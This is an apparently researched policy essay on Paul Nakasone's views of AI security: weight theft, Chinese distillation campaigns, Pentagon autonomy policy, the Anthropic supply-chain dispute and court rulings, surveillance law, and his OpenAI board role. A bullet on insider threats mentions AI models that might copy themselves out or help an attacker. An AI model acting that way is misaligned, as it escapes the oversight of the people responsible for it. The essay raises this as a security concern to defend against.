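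Those warnings apply especially to model weights. A company may spend a fortune training a model, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The thief can then remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Thiergart adds that algorithmic secrets, meaning the techniques that make training work better, may be even harder to protect, because some are only a few lines of code that an employee could remember.

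China had little motive for such theft until recently, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. That motive is growing because leading models now give their owners an advantage in hacking. Lohn's example was Anthropic's Mythos. Outsiders could not try it at the time, so a government that wanted to know its capabilities would have had to steal it. Anthropic and similar companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws found by their models, which makes the companies attractive targets even for spies who don't want the model weights.

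RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for protecting model weights. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can resist organised criminals and dishonest employees, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading American companies were between levels 2 and 3. The estimate was informal because the companies don't publish this information. War on the Rocks cites a harsher assessment from Gladstone AI, a consultancy, which found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.

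Reaching level 5 would mean rebuilding much of how an AI company works. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working on the problem, described several parts of the job:

- simplifying the computer systems drastically, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in;
- cutting the most sensitive systems off from outside networks;
- checking chips and other equipment for tampering, when much of the supply chain is abroad;
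- guarding against insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out or help an attacker.

No company could do this without government help. Thiergart also left open whether a company could serve customers with a model protected at level 5. Selling access requires some connection to the outside world, and a company that cuts it loses that income.

OpenAI took some steps in this direction in 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, the company restricted information about each project to staff admitted to it. It also installed fingerprint scanners at sensitive laboratories, blocked unapproved internet connections from internal systems, and kept some systems off outside networks. Staff found that the secrecy made it harder for teams to work together; one person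 said, "You either had everything or nothing." The article lists Nakasone's appointment among the company's security measures, but no public evidence shows which changes, if any, he proposed. The measures are sensible defences against spies and careless employees, but nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI had reached level 5.

### Copying a model without stealing it

Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, a developer could still copy its abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Yusuf Mahmood testified at a House hearing in April 2026 that Chinese companies open fraudulent accounts with an American AI company, send its model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that this also affects the military, because the Pentagon's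 AI tools are built on models that are also sold to the public. An adversary can learn from those models without breaking into any Pentagon system.

Nakasone's former agency, the NSA, joined CISA and the FBI in making the accusation official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The companies allegedly hid their requests behind middlemen known as "transfer stations" and switched to another route whenever an American company blocked them. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They advised American firms to share information about suspicious accounts and to make their answers to suspected distillers subtly less useful.

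The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but distilling GPT-5 cannot explain how good R1 was in January 2025, when Nakasone first took notice of it.

They say Moonshot AI used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This claim matters more now because a later model in that series, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the best whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December it was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The lag in hacking ability is longer, and the comparison leaves out American companies' unreleased models.

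People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The second view seems more likely. Of Nakasone's four inputs, distillation supplies data and reduces the computing a developer needs to find good solutions. The developer still needs chips, electricity and engineers who can build a model that learns from the American models' answers. If American companies block most distillation and the gap stays at about three months, the official's explanation will look wrong.

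Distillation also changes which models most need protection. A Chinese company can learn a good deal from a publicly sold model by paying for access, and if it is only three months behind, stolen weights would soon be out of date. The company cannot learn this way from an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot query. The Cipher Brief's essay argues that government should concentrate on helping companies protect unreleased models by warning them of foreign operations and publishing security guidance. ThreatBeat reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies for a similar purpose. But keeping a model private to prevent distillation gives spies a stronger reason to steal it, as Lohn's example of Mythos illustrates.

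### The objection to a race

Nakasone wants the United States to stay ahead, and the strongest reason to doubt that aim is what a close race would do to both countries. Thiergart expects AI progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research themselves. A country that fell a few months behind at that point might never catch up. Each government would have a strong incentive to sabotage the other's data centres, and little time to check whether its own systems were safe. Thiergart concludes that American companies need better security. The same reasoning also supports slowing the race, particularly since China has already placed hackers in American infrastructure and Nakasone himself worries about how a crisis might escalate.

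In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global agreement on how to slow AI development if necessary, with a way to verify that competitors were complying. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one to Anthropic's proposal, which would bind China as well. The difficulty with that proposal is whether inspectors could detect a secret training project. Either policy would need the security that Nakasone called for in 2023, because a government that agreed to slow down would still have to stop others from stealing its existing models.

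## Military use of AI and the government's ties with AI companies

Nakasone expects foreign adversaries to test the American principle that a person decides whether a weapon kills. In his March 2025 interview with The Record, he began with the war in Ukraine, where jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. One proposed answer is a drone that steers around the jamming and picks its own target. Adversaries, he said, "have no problems with the absence of a human in the loop", meaning a person who approves a decision before a machine carries it out. He named no country or weapon. A month earlier, in the DistrictCon speech that CyberScoop reported, he had said that AI-chosen targets were starting to challenge human control.

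Asked about machines that make decisions, Nakasone wondered whether one should decide on "a lethal run" and answered, "Perhaps not." He also asked whether software that finds or patches a weakness in a network must always wait for a person, but did not answer.

There is good reason to treat the two differently, because an administrator can usually reverse a bad patch, and an intruder who can spread in 29 minutes may not leave time for people to discuss a response. But the distinction is clearest when defending one's own network. Nakasone also said at DistrictCon that cyber operations were beginning to cause physical damage, and an AI agent that attacks a power grid without approval could kill people too.

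### What Pentagon policy requires

Nakasone told The Record that a weapon without human control would go against "all of our policies" at the Pentagon. "There is always a human in the loop for critical and lethal targeting," he said. The written policy is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each target.

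In fact, the directive allows the Pentagon to approve weapons that work without such a person. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop (2023) quotes, includes systems that can "select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". The human judgement may come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to switch the weapon on. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles in a sudden or massed attack on a base.

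The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not resolve Nakasone's question about networks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 version's phrase about human judgement without clarifying it. An "appropriate" level of judgement could mean that a person checks every strike, or only that someone approved the mission hours before.

Nakasone may have been describing how American forces usually operated when he said "always," but policy did not require a person to approve every lethal strike. This became important a year later, because if policy had required it, the Pentagon would have given up very little by agreeing not to use an AI model for lethal autonomous warfare.

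### Commercial AI and radical partnerships

Nakasone is much more confident about AI in intelligence work. He told The Record that translation had improved so much that agencies would need fewer linguists. He also imagined a war game in which a model given all of Xi Jinping's speeches and writings predicted Xi's actions, which generals and admirals now have to guess. He questioned how useful human spies would remain, because cameras and recognition software make it hard for anyone to move around unnoticed.

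Translation is the best supported of these because a linguist can check a sample of the output. The simulated Xi is harder to trust because a model trained on public speeches reflects what a leader wants people to hear, which may differ from what he would do in a crisis. Officers also have few real crises to test its predictions against.

The best tools for such work belong to private companies, which is one reason Nakasone wants "radical partnerships" between government, companies and universities. "No single sector can manage these challenges alone," he told a security industry conference, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Scope, Sophistication and Speed*. He has a precedent in the eleven companies that worked with Cyber Command and other agencies against Volt Typhoon. The companies and the government wanted the same thing in that case, but in early 2026 the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers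 wanted different things.

### The Anthropic dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history.

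On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would restrict its use in defence work on national security grounds, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

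Nakasone objected three days later, at an Aspen Institute conference in California. "This is not a supply chain risk," he said, according to Axios' *"Not a supply chain risk:" Ex-NSA, OpenAI board member*. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI." He wanted all the large AI companies to work with the government, and warned that singling out one American firm could undo decades of Pentagon efforts to build trust in Silicon Valley. He spoke a day before Hegseth signed the formal determination, so he was responding to the public announcements, not the Pentagon's written reasons.

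The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had proposed granting exceptions to its restrictions if officials called the company in real time. Commanders could not plan around approval that the company might refuse. Michael also feared that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a war. He was alarmed that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

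Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over its lawful uses.

Anthropic said it was describing the limits of its product. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. But the company also called the two restrictions essential to its purpose and values, so the dispute was not only about reliability, and better test results might not have resolved it.

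The facts about control favour Anthropic. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change a model it has delivered or shut that model down. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American weapons.

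### Two courts, two laws

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation made under the first law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

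On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a broader 2018 law, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Two of the three judges held that this requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version to behave in a certain way. Anthropic cannot access models it has already delivered, but the two judges did not consider this decisive because the Pentagon will need newer ones.

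That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests and replaces them every few months. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

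On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The second designation remains in effect for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

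Nakasone's statement that Anthropic is "not a supply chain risk" is therefore right under one law and, so far, wrong under the other. His practical argument does not depend on either ruling. Even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon could buy from another company, which would have given commanders the certainty they wanted. The designation went further by punishing Anthropic for the terms it offered, which gives other companies a reason not to voice their doubts.

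His prediction about lost trust has less support so far. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified Pentagon systems within days of Anthropic's refusal. According to news reports in April, the NSA, Nakasone's old agency, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, so Anthropic kept working with parts of the government despite being blacklisted. Some OpenAI and Google employees did object, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Nakasone wants every major AI company to be a partner, but his reported remarks do not address the hardest question, which is whether a partner may refuse a lawful use.

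### Surveillance and the law

At the same conference, Nakasone addressed the fear that agencies could use AI for mass surveillance. Axios reports that he said surveillance powers must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and key presidential orders. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The surveillance act requires a special court's approval for much intelligence collection inside the United States, and presidential orders govern much of the collection abroad. Nakasone also said lawmakers needed to think critically about how to monitor military uses of AI. He argued that the public had to trust intelligence agencies and be confident that "what we are doing is by the letter of the law".

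Anthropic saw the law itself as the problem, and told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Agencies can lawfully obtain a great deal of information about Americans, including by buying it from commercial data brokers. Much of the protection Americans have had comes from the fact that agencies never had enough analysts to read it all. A model that can combine millions of people's purchases, movements and contacts removes that limit, and agencies could use it without breaking the law. As NSA director, Nakasone confirmed in a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency bought records of some domestic internet traffic.

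Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Legal rules are a weak defence against this because they depend on an official knowing what the search will gather.

Nakasone's answer still has some merit because the laws he listed are enforceable and elected lawmakers can change them for every supplier at once, whereas a contract binds only one company and lasts only until the government finds another. His call for monitoring by lawmakers also suggests he does not think the present arrangements are enough. But Axios does not report him proposing what Congress should inspect or forbid, and members could not easily monitor classified uses that the agencies do not disclose to them.

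### Whether the government can use AI well

Nakasone worries about careless use of AI in government as well as abuse. In March 2025 The Record asked him about the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, whose staff were using AI tools inside federal systems and in some cases adding code. He said he did not know the details but that the description "gives me pause". Adversaries look for privileged users to follow into a network. Federal agencies therefore review changes to their systems and grant new software an "authority to operate" only after checking its security. He admitted the process was frustrating, but said there was "always a challenge when those steps are skipped".

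The objection applies especially to AI tools, because a tool that automates office work needs access to the files and accounts that an intruder wants. But slow approval may leave agencies defending themselves with old models against attackers who have new ones. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects, and leading models now become outdated much faster than that.

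Nakasone also supported the NSA's 2026 reorganisation on the condition that the agency carry it out well. Few people would disagree with that condition, and it provides no standard for judging the new structure. A more useful test would be whether the AI mission centre can hire and keep people who understand the technology.

Otto reports that Nakasone put the average age of the government's national security workforce at 47, and said that half the staff are over 50, only 10 per cent are under 30 and 13.5 per cent could retire immediately. Nakasone had told reporters at DEF CON in August 2024 that experienced staff had to pass on what they knew to younger colleagues, according to Defense One (2024).

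The government has made recruitment harder. Nakasone criticised the blanket dismissal of probationary employees in 2025 because many were new talent that agencies had just recruited. Otto notes that federal cybersecurity staff may now face significant pay cuts. In October 2026 Nakasone asked the government to show that it values public service, and objected to the idea that public service is for "people that can't get jobs on the outside". Respect might persuade some people to stay, but it is unlikely to make up for a pay cut when AI companies are hiring the same specialists.

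Agencies that cannot recruit them will depend more on companies such as OpenAI, both for the technology and advice about how to use it. That would make Nakasone's position more awkward, because he sits on OpenAI's board.

### The OpenAI seat

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board about four months after he left the NSA. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, responded on X by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He said there was only one reason to put a former NSA director on the board, and called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the appointment and told Axios that nobody in the security community was more respected than Nakasone.

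Warner was praising Nakasone's competence and Snowden was questioning whom it would serve, so they could both be right. Snowden offered no evidence that OpenAI would hand users' conversations to the NSA, and Nakasone said in March 2025 that he had no relationship with the government and was in a cooling-off period. But Nakasone, an OpenAI director, wants companies and intelligence agencies to work together much more closely, and users who tell ChatGPT private things cannot check for themselves how far that cooperation goes.

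Some hackers distrust him for other reasons. In August 2025 he appeared on stage at DEF CON with the conference's founder, Jeff Moss. At the end Jeremy Hammond, who had gone to prison for hacking the intelligence contractor Stratfor, called Nakasone a "war criminal" and shouted "Free Palestine". Staff threw Hammond out, as Poulson recounts. The protest was about American support for Israel's war in Gaza, not about AI or OpenAI. But it suggests a limit to radical partnerships, because some people with the skills Nakasone wants to recruit object to how the military would use those skills.

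Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, places Nakasone's appointment at the start of a trend of OpenAI hiring former officials, which continued with Dan Driscoll in November 2026. Gwanhoo Lee of American University told her that OpenAI makes such hires to strengthen its relationship and its business with government agencies. He also raised a possible conflict of interest in Driscoll's case. Driscoll will advise governments on using AI for national security, which is closer to sales than Nakasone's role on the board. But Nakasone has a similar incentive when he recommends that the government rely on AI companies.

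Nakasone's defence of Anthropic is the best evidence, though not proof, that he does not simply repeat what suits OpenAI. He criticised the exclusion of a direct competitor just as OpenAI was taking on classified Pentagon work. But OpenAI also stood to gain from his argument, because a government that can blacklist one AI company over contract terms can do the same to another.

His conflict of interest is greater when he vouches for OpenAI's safety. In March 2025 The Record asked him about the ethics of AI, and he said "we have done a very good job" of making sure released models were safe and well tested. He sits on the board committee that oversees safety, so he was partly judging his own work, and he gave no test results. He thought the company was only beginning to understand its effects on jobs, education and medicine.
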